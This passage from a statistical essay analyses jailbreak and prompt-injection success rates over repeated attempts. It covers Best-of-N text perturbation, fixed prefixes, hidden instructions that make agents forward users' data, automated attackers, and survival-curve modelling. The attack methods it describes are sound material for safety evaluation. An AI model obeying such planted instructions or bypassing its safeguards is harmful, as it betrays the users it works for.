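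Having 88% of joint flags correct is not enough at this number of attempts. The two judges agreed on 5,092 flags. If 12% of those were wrong, there were roughly 600 false alarms in nearly four million harmless answers, a false-alarm rate e of about 0.016%. If such errors were spread evenly, about 80% of safe requests would get at least one joint false alarm in 10,000 attempts. The number of requests that never failed was 0 of 400 when judged by Granite, 5 when judged by HarmBench and 39 when both had to agree. Even 39 may well be too low, because false alarms are counted as failures.

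The errors were also uneven across requests. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked 97 answers that only Granite had flagged and found that 2 were harmful. Such answers made up about 1.4% of all answers to those requests, so a tester relying on Granite would typically see the first "failure" within about 50 attempts, and it would almost certainly be a false alarm. Biroli had also tried to correct for false alarms by fitting a single false-alarm rate, e, to all requests, which came out at about 0.3%. That is several times too low for the hardest requests, which determine the end of the survival curve.

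The judges also missed 3 harmful answers in a sample of 96 that both had passed. The sample is small, with a 95% interval from 1% to 9%, but it represents 3.8 million answers. Even the low end would mean about 40,000 harmful answers that neither judge caught, compared with roughly 29,000 harmful answers among all those flagged. HarmBench's flags are mostly right, but its count of harmful answers is probably much too low.

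*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges against human labels on answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges did little better than guessing. The test was deliberately hard because the earlier flagging had removed the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so its results provide little information about e. They do show that a single flag can be weak evidence of harm. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request and multiplying the ASR by the share of flags that people confirm. In its main example, the attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request ranked first before this correction and last after it.

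Multiplying is a rough remedy because it treats every request as if it had exactly one flag. If 14% of flags are real and flags are independent, a request with ten flags has a 78% chance (1 − 0.86^10) of having at least one real one. At the 2% rate Biroli found on the hardest requests, that chance is only about 18%. Requiring judges to agree helped in Biroli's data, but it also doesn't replace checking, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

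It is safer to have a person read the flagged answer before it counts as a failure. If that person rejects a flag that had stopped testing, the request's record changes from (t, 1) to (t, 0), and Kaplan–Meier can treat it as censored. This works only if false alarms are equally frequent for all requests. Granite's false alarms occurred in nearly 4% of attempts on Biroli's other 380 requests, compared with 1.4% on the 20 hardest. Censoring at each rejected flag would therefore remove the easier requests sooner and leave the curve too high. Resuming the test at attempt t + 1 avoids that bias.

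## What published repeated-attempt results show

Testers rarely publish complete attack logs. Most report ASR@N at two or three values of N, which is enough to check whether the hazard stayed constant between them. An experiment from December 2024 went up to N = 10,000, on models that are now outdated. Since then, many new figures have come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside their models.

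### Ten thousand varied attempts at each request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, stopping at the first attempt that a language model judged successful. Each attempt made small random changes to the request's text, kept it readable, and ignored earlier answers. The researchers then read every flagged answer and rejected the false alarms. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

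Asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests, which is one of the 159. Within 100 varied attempts the share was 41%, and within 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o went from 50% at 100 attempts to 89% at 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro held out longer, with 24% at 500 attempts and 50% at 10,000. (At 500 attempts the paper gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two figures are probably swapped, since GPT-4o had the higher rate at both 100 and 10,000.)

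Random changes to the text accounted for much of the success. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts got the model to comply with 3.5 times as many requests as 500 attempts with the wording unchanged. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the final success rate by less than one might expect, because the changing text still varied the answers. The drop ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

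A message that had worked once often failed when sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful message another 100 times, and on average it worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on GPT-4o. An attacker who has found one such message can still expect it to work again within a few more tries.

### Turning success rates into hazards

Two published success rates are enough to repeat the calculation that gave Phi-3 Mini's early and late hazards. With S(N) = 1 − ASR@N, the average hazard over attempts a + 1 to b is

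h = 1 − [S(b) / S(a)]^(1/(b − a)).

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, S(100) is 0.59 and S(10,000) is 0.22, so about 37% of the requests that survived the first 100 attempts also survived the next 9,900. A constant hazard of about 0.010% per attempt, or one in ten thousand, would have produced the same drop.

| Model | Attempts | Survival at start and end | Average hazard per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 to 100 | 1.00 to 0.59 | 0.53% |
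| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101 to 10,000 | 0.59 to 0.22 | 0.010% |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 100 | 1.00 to 0.50 | 0.69% |
| GPT-4o | 101 to 10,000 | 0.50 to 0.11 | 0.015% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 to 500 | 1.00 to 0.76 | 0.055% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 501 to 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.50 | 0.0044% |

The hazard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning the chance that its safeguards fail on the next attempt if they have held so far, was 0.53% during the first hundred attempts and about fifty times lower afterward. The safeguards still held on about 35 of the 159 requests at the end. If the hazard had stayed at 0.53%, they would have failed on practically all 159 by attempt 2,000.

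Some of that drop may come from how Hughes and colleagues drew their curves. To avoid running the whole experiment many times, they shuffled each request's record of refusals and successes 100 times and averaged the results. If a record ends at its first success, as the stopping rule implies, shuffling moves that success earlier, on average to the middle of the record. For a request with a p of 0.1%, the real chance of failing within 100 attempts is 9.5%, but the shuffled records would give about 28%. The value at 10,000 attempts stays the same, so shuffling makes the early hazard look too high and the later hazard too low.

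The bias is far too small to explain the whole drop, though. If all 159 requests had the same constant chance of success on each attempt, and that chance gave 78% at 10,000 attempts, the true ASR@100 would be 1.5%, and shuffling would raise it to roughly 7%. The published figure is 41%. So the hazard did fall, but the published averages don't show by how much.

The rates at 10,000 attempts are, if anything, too low. When the researchers rejected a flag that had ended a test, they counted the request as one that had never failed, instead of treating it as censored when testing stopped, long before attempt 10,000. Hughes and colleagues say this produced a false plateau in the curves for some models, including Claude 3 Opus. Their error bars cover only the variation between shuffles, not the additional variation from using a different set of 159 requests. For the 78% rate, sampling of requests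 alone gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 84%.

The hazard also depends on the attack. The researchers repeated the experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same requests, but put a fixed text in front of each one. With that text alone, the model complied with 6.3% of the requests. Combining the text with the random changes raised the success rate to 74% after 274 attempts, while the random changes alone had needed about 6,000 attempts to reach that rate. The average hazard was therefore 0.49% per attempt with the text and 0.022% without it. The medium also mattered. After 7,200 attempts, GPT-4o's safeguards had failed on 87% of the requests when they were sent as text and on 56% when they were sent as pictures of text.

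### When the attacker is not the user

Many of the newer figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone. The instruction might be to forward the user's private messages, and the safeguard fails if the agent obeys. The user is the likely victim here, rather than the person asking for something harmful as in the attacks described so far. The agent should therefore ignore the hidden instruction and continue the user's ordinary task instead of refusing it.

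A scenario, meaning a task and the harmful action the attacker wants, takes the place of the request. An attempt is one planted text that the agent encounters in one run. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so outside a test, a hundred attempts may come from a hundred people's agents opening the same page rather than from one person trying repeatedly. But the attacker often can't see how an agent reacted to a planted text, which makes it harder to improve the next one.

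### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The security company Gray Swan runs a public arena in which thousands of people try to break AI agents. It built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, charts the attacks' success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%.

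| Attempts N | Measured ASR@N | ASR@N if p stayed at 4.7% | Average hazard since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 0.65% |

In the second row, survival falls from 0.953 to 0.664 over nine attempts. The ratio is 0.697, and its ninth root is 0.961, so the hazard is 3.9% per attempt. In the third row, survival falls from 0.664 to 0.370 over ninety attempts, and the same calculation gives a hazard of 0.65% per attempt.

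Over the first ten attempts, constant p is a decent description. A tester who had stopped there would have estimated p at about 4.0% and predicted a 98% success rate at 100 attempts, when the measured rate was 63%. So a curve that looks like constant p over ten attempts can depart from it badly over a hundred. The 0.65% is itself an average over ninety attempts. The hazard may have been 3% at attempt 11 and almost nothing at attempt 100, and three points on a curve can't settle that. (As with Phi-3 Mini, the fall need not mean that the safeguard grew stronger.)

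The 63% probably combines hidden instructions with attacks by the user. The Decoder calls all of it prompt injection, but the Opus 4.5 card has one chart for hidden instructions alone and another that adds attacks by the user, including ordinary jailbreaks. In the card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic puts Opus 4.5 at only 16.5% after 100 attempts for hidden instructions alone, after correcting grading errors. Over all 100 attempts, the 63% corresponds to an average hazard of 0.99% per attempt, and the 16.5% to 0.18%. Anyone who quotes the 63% as the risk from a poisoned web page is probably overstating the per-attempt risk about fivefold.

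On the corrected test, Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% at 100 attempts, or 21.7% with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Extended thinking had helped earlier models, and Anthropic, which had no access to the test scenarios, could not explain why it made this result worse.

### Two hundred attempts at each scenario

Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which refines its attacks as it goes. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports Shade's success rate in one set of scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface, by looking at the screen and clicking. When the agent used extended thinking, the rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% at 200. Added safeguards that look for injected instructions lowered these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%.

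The average hazard over attempts 2 to 200 was 0.67% without the added safeguards and 0.37% with them. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding by attempt 16, but about a fifth of the scenarios lasted through 200 attempts.

These percentages are based on very few scenarios. All the published rates at 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth, and the later card for Claude Opus 5 gives the number of test cases as 14. So 78.6% is 11 scenarios, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 92%, and 57.1% is 8 scenarios, with an interval of about 33% to 79%. Each scenario changes the result by about seven points, which can produce odd comparisons. In the Opus 4.5 card, for example, the added safeguards lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt rate in this kind of test from 14.2% to 9.1% but raised its rate at 200 attempts from 85.7% to 92.9%,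 a difference of one scenario.

The 17.8% is presumably the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is how Anthropic defines the figure in the Opus 5 card. It can't be the share of 14 first attempts that succeeded, because 2 of 14 is 14.3% and 3 of 14 is 21.4%. If Shade improved with practice, its first attempts succeeded less often than 17.8% of the time. A lower first-attempt rate would hardly change the average hazard over attempts 2 to 200, which would be 0.77% instead of 0.67% even if no first attempt had succeeded.

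In coding scenarios, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts, with or without extended thinking or the added safeguards. Without the added safeguards, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 10.0% of the scenarios with extended thinking and 17.5% without it.

For Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These figures can be used to check whether every attempt in every scenario had the same p, since the first would then predict the second. The table covers models with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

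| Test | Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a failure, if p were the same everywhere | Scenarios with a failure, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 14 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
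| Web browser, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Web browser, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 of 129 |

The prediction is too high in every row, most of all for Opus 5 at the graphical interface. The published success rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, all in one scenario. The attacker succeeded on roughly 7.5% of attempts in that scenario and on none of the 2,600 attempts in the other thirteen, so the published rate doesn't describe either group. In the browser test, the attacker succeeded on an average of more than four out of ten attempts in the 11 scenarios where there were any successes.

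A safeguard can lower the per-attempt attack success rate without reducing the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds. Filters that inspect incoming text cut Opus 5's per-attempt rate at the graphical interface from 0.54% to 0.25%, but attacks still succeeded in one scenario, the same number as without the filters. In the browser, a stronger set of safeguards that also checks the agent's actions brought both measures to zero. The browser result is also less vulnerable to judging errors than most, because a program checks whether the harmful action took place.

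### Fifteen attempts with borrowed attacks

By 2026 the Claude models scored so well on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting it. Gray Swan built the replacement with government institutes and several developers. It contains 1,130 prompt-injection attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks come from another public competition, and the builders again kept those that had worked on several models. The results cover up to 15 attempts.

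| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@15 | ASR@15 if p stayed constant | Average hazard, attempts 2 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, failed more often on one attempt than Opus 5 did within fifteen. Its hazard also fell clearly after the first attempt. For Opus 5, rounding could explain much of the apparent fall. A published rate of 0.2% may be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, and a constant hazard of 0.15% would give a 2.2% failure rate within 15 attempts, close to the measured 2.0%. When failures are this rare, developers need to publish another decimal place for readers to see how the hazard changes over repeated attempts.

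OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. Averaged across scenarios, 8.5% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average hazards over the 15 attempts are 0.59% and 2.1%, respectively.

The same card also includes a jailbreak test with automated attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI plots the results against the attacker's budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the plot shows the survival function S(n). Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which covers the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use. In the rest of the card, OpenAI reports only per-query rates. On its own prompt-injection test, robustness rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79%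 for Astra, which means p fell from 3.8% to 0.2%. Converting these rates into ASR@15 would require knowing how the failures are spread across scenarios, as the Opus 5 figures show.

### The attacker's part in the curve

An average hazard over attempts 2 to 200 treats attempt 150 like attempt 2. That is reasonable for Best-of-N, where each variation is random, but not for an attacker like Shade, which may write a better attack at attempt 150 because of the results of earlier attempts. The hazard could also rise within a single scenario while the average over all scenarios falls, and figures at two values of N would not show that rise.

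Counting attempts also leaves out any practice beforehand. For the Opus 5 coding test, Gray Swan had already optimized the attacker against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, so even its first recorded attempt benefited from that practice. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up in such detail, and Anthropic adds that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Both points suggest that the published hazards are higher than most attackers would achieve.

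A selected attack set can overstate or understate a model's vulnerability. Attacks that worked on several models are stronger than a typical attempt, which raises ASR@1. But they were all written for other targets, so someone who works on the new model itself may do much better. Results for Opus 4.5 show how large that difference can be. With extended thinking, its attack success rate was 0% after 200 attempts in the original graphical-interface test. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger attacker, and the rate for the same model was 28.0% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200.

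In the coding results, Opus 4.6 had no failures in 200 attempts, while the newer Opus 5 failed in 13 of 40 scenarios. This doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5 is weaker, because the attacker changed between the two tests. But a changed attacker doesn't explain every decline, since some models do get worse. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reported poorer coding results than for Opus 4.7.

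Results are even harder to compare between developers. After the Opus 4.8 card came out in May 2026, VentureBeat compared it with the safety documents of three other developers and found that no two measured the same thing. OpenAI had given GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one kind of connection. Anthropic had published a 31.5% success rate for professional attackers in a browser. Subtracting OpenAI's score from one gives 3.7%, which can't be meaningfully compared with 31.5% because the attacks and settings differed. At the time, only Anthropic had published prompt-injection rates for more than one number of attempts.

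Both companies now report results on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the results are not fully comparable. In the Opus 5 card, the Claude models ran without added safeguards, while other developers' models ran in their publicly available versions, with any safeguards those include. The OpenAI card describes the tested version of Astra as having safeguards enabled. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% at 15 attempts in one card and 27.0% in the other, apparently mainly because the second set of attacks is larger and partly newer.

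Sol was in both tests, so Astra and Opus 5 can be roughly compared through it. Astra's average hazard was about 28% of Sol's on the larger set, and Opus 5's was about 9% of Sol's on the smaller one. If the added attacks were equally hard on every model and both companies tested Sol under the same conditions, Astra's hazard would be about three times that of Opus 5. Neither condition is certain, so a test of both models on the same 1,810 attacks could easily give a different ratio.

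## Why the pooled hazard falls when no safeguard has grown stronger

In most of the tests described so far, the average hazard was lower late in the test than at the start, in some cases by a factor of fifty. As with Phi-3 Mini, this is usually because weakly protected requests fail first and drop out, so the late average mostly comes from well protected ones. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that safeguards harden under attack.

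### An example with two kinds of request

Suppose a set contains 50 weakly protected requests, each with a p of 10%, and 50 well protected ones, each with a p of 0.1%. Suppose also that neither p changes. The pooled hazard at any attempt is the average p of the requests that have not failed yet.

| Attempt | Weakly protected requests left (expected) | Well protected requests left (expected) | Pooled hazard |
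|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.05% |
| 11 | 17.4 | 49.5 | 2.7% |
| 21 | 6.1 | 49.0 | 1.2% |
| 51 | 0.3 | 47.6 | 0.15% |
| 101 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 0.10% |

The pooled hazard falls fiftyfold, although the fiftieth attempt at a weakly protected request is exactly as dangerous as the first.

The size of each step depends on how much the remaining requests differ. Let h(t) be the average p of the requests left at attempt t, and V(t) the variance of p among them. A request stays in the test with probability 1 − p, so the average p of those left at the next attempt is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by the mean of 1 − p. This works out to

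h(t + 1) = h(t) − V(t) / (1 − h(t)).

In the example, the variance at the start is 0.0495², or about 0.00245, and the hazard drops from 5.05% to 4.79% in one attempt. Because a variance is never negative, the pooled hazard can't rise if each request's p is constant. It falls at every attempt until all the remaining requests have the same p.

Mixing can make the pooled hazard fall even while every safeguard is getting weaker. Suppose that every p in the example doubles steadily over the first 50 attempts, from 10% to 20% and from 0.1% to 0.2%. The pooled hazard still falls, from 5.05% to about 0.2%, because almost no weakly protected requests remain by then.

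Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that its weakly protected requests have a p of 5% instead of 10%. The second model is at least as safe on every request, yet its pooled hazard at attempt 51 is 0.47%, three times that of the first, because more of its weakly protected requests are still in the test. A tester who compared only the late hazards would choose the first model, which is the worse one.

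### Air conditioners and life tables

Engineers ran into the same problem with aircraft. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (first published in 1963), Proschan (2000) examined the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. When he pooled the data from all the planes, the failure rate seemed to fall with time, as if the equipment improved with use. Each plane's times followed an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric distribution, so each plane had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed from plane to plane. Proschan explained the pooled pattern with the theorem that a mixture of distributions whose failure rates never rise also has a failure rate that never rises. He suggested that falling failure rates in other fields might have the same cause.

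Demographers use the term "frailty" for hidden differences in individuals' risk of death. A person with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard death rate at every age. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built life tables that allow for these differences. They concluded that ordinary tables underestimate how fast individuals age, because the frailest people die early and the death rates at older ages come from the less frail survivors. According to *The Deviant Dynamics*, several researchers had discovered the mathematics independently.

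Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected cases in which the pooled rate misleads. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes. Each prisoner could be gradually reforming, or there could be two groups with constant hazards, and the group more likely to reoffend goes back to prison early. In their numerical illustration, 80% of a population has a hazard of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75. They warn that such a curve can lead to bad policy when an intervention depends on how individuals respond. A developer who thought the falling hazard meant that safeguards were getting stronger might overestimate how safe it is to let users retry fifty times.

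Leaving out differences between subjects also biases a Cox regression. Ridder and Verbakel show in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model* that the estimated baseline hazard then rises too little or falls too much, and the estimated effects of the covariates are too small. A tester who ignored differences between requests could therefore underestimate how much a new filter or attack changes the hazard. Talokar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving each harmful task its own baseline hazard.

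### When p follows a Beta distribution

Real requests have more than two levels of difficulty. Hughes and colleagues found that the number of attempts before the first failure in their Best-of-N experiment was spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that difficulty varies gradually. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts raised the attack success rate by 18 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raised it by another 20.

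A convenient way to describe a gradual range is the Beta distribution, which gives p a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

for p between 0 and 1. Its mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density climbs steeply towards p = 0, so many requests have a very small p.

The pooled hazard follows in two steps. A request with failure probability p survives t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − p)^(t − 1). Multiplying the density by this factor gives another Beta distribution, with b + t − 1 in place of b. The pooled hazard at attempt t is the mean of that new distribution:

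h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1).

(The same formula describes what a tester should believe about one request drawn at random from the set. After t − 1 refusals, it gives the probability that the next attempt succeeds. In that sense the falling hazard is a perfectly good prediction, as long as nobody takes it for a change in the safeguard.)

Survival is the product of the chances of getting through each attempt,

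S(N) = [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + N − 1) / (a + b + N − 1)].

For large t, the hazard is close to a/t, so the hazards over N attempts add up to roughly a ln N. Survival falls in proportion to exp(−a ln N), which equals N^(−a). In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the exact version of this result and use it to forecast success rates, assuming that each request has one fixed p and that attempts are independent.

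Under a constant hazard p, every further 1/p attempts remove about 63% of the remaining requests. Under a Beta distribution with a = 0.37, once N is large, the total number of attempts has to increase tenfold to remove 57% of the remaining requests.

### Testing the Beta curve on Claude Opus 4.5

The published success rates for Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%) provide a small test of the Beta curve. The curve has two parameters, so it can match two of the rates exactly. Matching the rates at 1 and 100 attempts gives a ≈ 0.37 and b ≈ 7.4. With these values, the curve predicts a success rate of about 27.5% at 10 attempts, six points below the measured rate.

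The miss is evidence against the smooth Beta shape, but mixing can still explain the data. If 37% of the scenarios never fail and the other 63% all have a p of about 7.5%, the mix also matches the rates at 1 and 100 attempts, and it predicts 34.0% at 10, very close to the measured 33.6%. Among all mixes in which each scenario's p stays constant and that match the rates at 1 and 100 attempts, the predicted rate at 10 ranges from about 13% to 34%. A measured rate clearly above 34% would have required another explanation, such as attackers who improved during the first ten attempts.

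The fit with two groups doesn't prove that two groups exist. With a few dozen scenarios, chance could move the rate at 10 attempts by several points. Three rates are also too few to rule out that attackers learned or that safeguards changed. Some mixing is still almost certain, because the rates probably combine attacks through hidden instructions with attacks by the user, which succeed more often.

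### Power laws from requests that fail exponentially

Hughes and colleagues found that −ln(ASR@N) fell roughly as a power of N for most of their models, so plotting it against N on logarithmic scales gave nearly a straight line. When safeguards have failed on nearly all requests, −ln(ASR@N) is almost the same as survival. At an ASR of 78%, −ln(ASR@N) is 0.25 and survival is 0.22, but at 41% they are 0.89 and 0.59.

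Power-law survival across pooled requests was puzzling because survival for a single request with constant p falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how exponential declines on individual requests can combine into a power law. After N attempts, the safeguard has failed on most requests with p well above 1/N and has held on most with p well below 1/N. Survival is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1), that share is proportional to (1/N)^a, which is a power law.

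They proved this in both directions. If the density of p near zero is close to C × p^(a − 1), then −ln(ASR@N) approaches C × Γ(a) × N^(−a) as N grows, where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function. Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a can arise only from a density of this form. Beta distributions have this form, including an even spread of p between 0 and 1, which gives S(N) = 1/(N + 1). But if p is spread evenly between 1% and 100%, no request has a p below 1%, and survival falls exponentially once N is well beyond 100.

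For text attacks, Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted exponents for the Best-of-N data range from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, with 0.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller exponent means more requests take a very large number of attempts to succeed.

Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law, as its −ln(ASR@N) fell faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by the absence of very hard requests. The safeguards failed on all 159 requests within the allowed attempts, so there was no group with a p near zero to slow the curve's fall. That explanation fits the theorem, but judge errors may have contributed. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% for what seems to be the same model, after people had rejected false alarms. If it is the same model, the records for nine or ten requests ended at a false alarm, and nobody knows how long the safeguards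 would have held against those requests. They could be the very hard requests that seemed to be missing.

The Best-of-N data also can't confirm that each request's survival falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the data request by request, but as they acknowledge in an appendix, the attempts at each request stopped at the first success. This leaves one lifetime per request, and a single lifetime of 800 attempts could fit a constant, rising or falling hazard. Their better evidence comes from a different task, in which small language models made 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems.

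In Best-of-N, the exponential follows from the design. The attempts ignored earlier answers, so each request's p stayed constant as long as the provider did not change the model during the test.

A power law also cannot last forever on a fixed set of requests. If the smallest p among the 159 requests is above zero, survival eventually falls exponentially, and if some requests have a p of exactly zero, the curve levels off instead. The exponent also depends on the choice of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws turn up partly because people build benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers find power laws interesting enough to report. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted a and b are specific to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exponent of 0.31 is therefore not a fixed property of the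 model, and adding twenty very hard requests to the set would lower it.

### Requests, wordings and samples

Whether an attempt succeeds depends on the request, its wording, and the tokens the model samples. Only differences between test cases that persist across attempts make the pooled hazard fall. If the attacker picks a new wording at random for each attempt, a request's hazard is the average p over all possible wordings, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. If the attacker instead picks one wording and keeps sending it, differences between wordings also persist and add to the fall in the pooled hazard.

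The evidence for lasting differences between requests is strong. Hughes and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-4o mini with new random seeds and ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed. The rankings from separate runs correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. If all requests had the same p, the correlation would have been near zero. Lifetimes vary widely by chance even when p is the same, so correlations this high suggest that p differs by a factor of ten or more between many of the requests.

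Rankings also agreed between different models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the request itself. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers. That defence apparently protects against a different set of requests.

Resending a message that worked once helps separate the effect of its wording from chance. Hughes and colleagues summarize their results as such messages working again about 20% of the time. Their detailed averages are 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

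To see what a repeat rate of 20% implies, take a request with a p of 0.1% when the wording is random. If wording made no difference, a successful message would work again only 0.1% of the time. If wording decided everything, it would work every time. A repeat rate of 20% would arise if one wording in 200 had a 20% chance of success and all the others had none. More generally, let p(w) be the chance of success with wording w. Messages with a high p(w) are more likely to be among the successes, so the expected repeat rate is

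r = (mean of p(w)²) / (mean of p(w)).

The wording accounts for (r − p)/(1 − p) of the variance in outcomes, which is close to r when p is small. So for a single request, a repeat rate of 20% means that about a fifth of the variance comes from the wording and the rest from random sampling.

At temperature 0, where sampling adds very little randomness, the repeat rates split between many messages that worked nearly every time and many that almost never did. The messages that stopped working had presumably succeeded at first through an unlikely draw.

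Because of these proportions, a tester with a hundred attempts can better estimate the p that a Best-of-N attacker faces by sending a hundred different wordings than by sending one message a hundred times. Repeating one message mostly measures the p of that wording, which may be zero even when a similar wording has a p of 20%.

### Why one pooled curve cannot settle the question

The design of Best-of-N rules out hardening, but it could happen in many other settings. Earlier refusals in a long conversation may make the next refusal more likely, a provider may apply stricter filters to an account after several harmful requests, and a developer may patch the model halfway through a test. A tester then needs to know how much of a falling hazard comes from mixing and how much from a change in the safeguards.

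The pooled curve alone can't show whether the hazard falls because safeguards harden or because scenarios with different failure rates are mixed together. The Beta curve for Opus 4.5 came from scenarios that each had a constant p. Identical scenarios whose safeguards all hardened would produce the same expected number of first failures at each attempt if their hazard followed a/(a + b + t − 1), falling from 4.7% at attempt 1 to 2.2% at attempt 10 and 0.34% at attempt 100. More scenarios would make the curve more precise without favouring either explanation. Many combinations of mixing and changing safeguards would also fit, including some in which the safeguards weaken while mixing pulls the pooled hazard down.

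Economists studying unemployment face the same question, since people who have been out of work for a long time find jobs at a lower rate. Either long unemployment harms their chances, or the most employable people leave first. A common model adds hidden frailty to Cox regression as a third factor:

h(t | x, v) = v × ψ(t) × exp(βx),

where v is the frailty and the baseline ψ(t) is a change over time that affects everyone alike. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that the effects of v and ψ(t) cannot be told apart. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, replied that they can, provided the model includes observed variables x.

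The two-kind example shows why an observed variable helps. Suppose a prefix doubles the p of every request. At attempt 1, the pooled hazard with the prefix is twice the hazard without it. By attempt 21, the safeguards on nearly all the weakly protected requests have failed in the prefix group, and its pooled hazard is 0.36 times that of the group without the prefix. By attempt 101, only well protected requests remain in both groups, and the ratio is back at 2. If all requests were identical and every safeguard hardened along the same ψ(t), the ratio would be 2 at every attempt, so the changing ratio reveals the mixing.

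The method works only if the prefix multiplies the hazard of every request by the same factor at every attempt. A prefix that helps with phishing emails but not with malware would also make the ratio change, and a tester could mistake that change for hidden frailty.

*The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives further conditions under which the two effects can be separated, including some for models without observed variables. In those models, the researcher assumes a particular formula for how the hazard changes with time, and the data then determine the rest. The result can depend heavily on the formula, and there is little basis for choosing one for a chatbot's refusals.

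### Repeated measurements that can tell the difference

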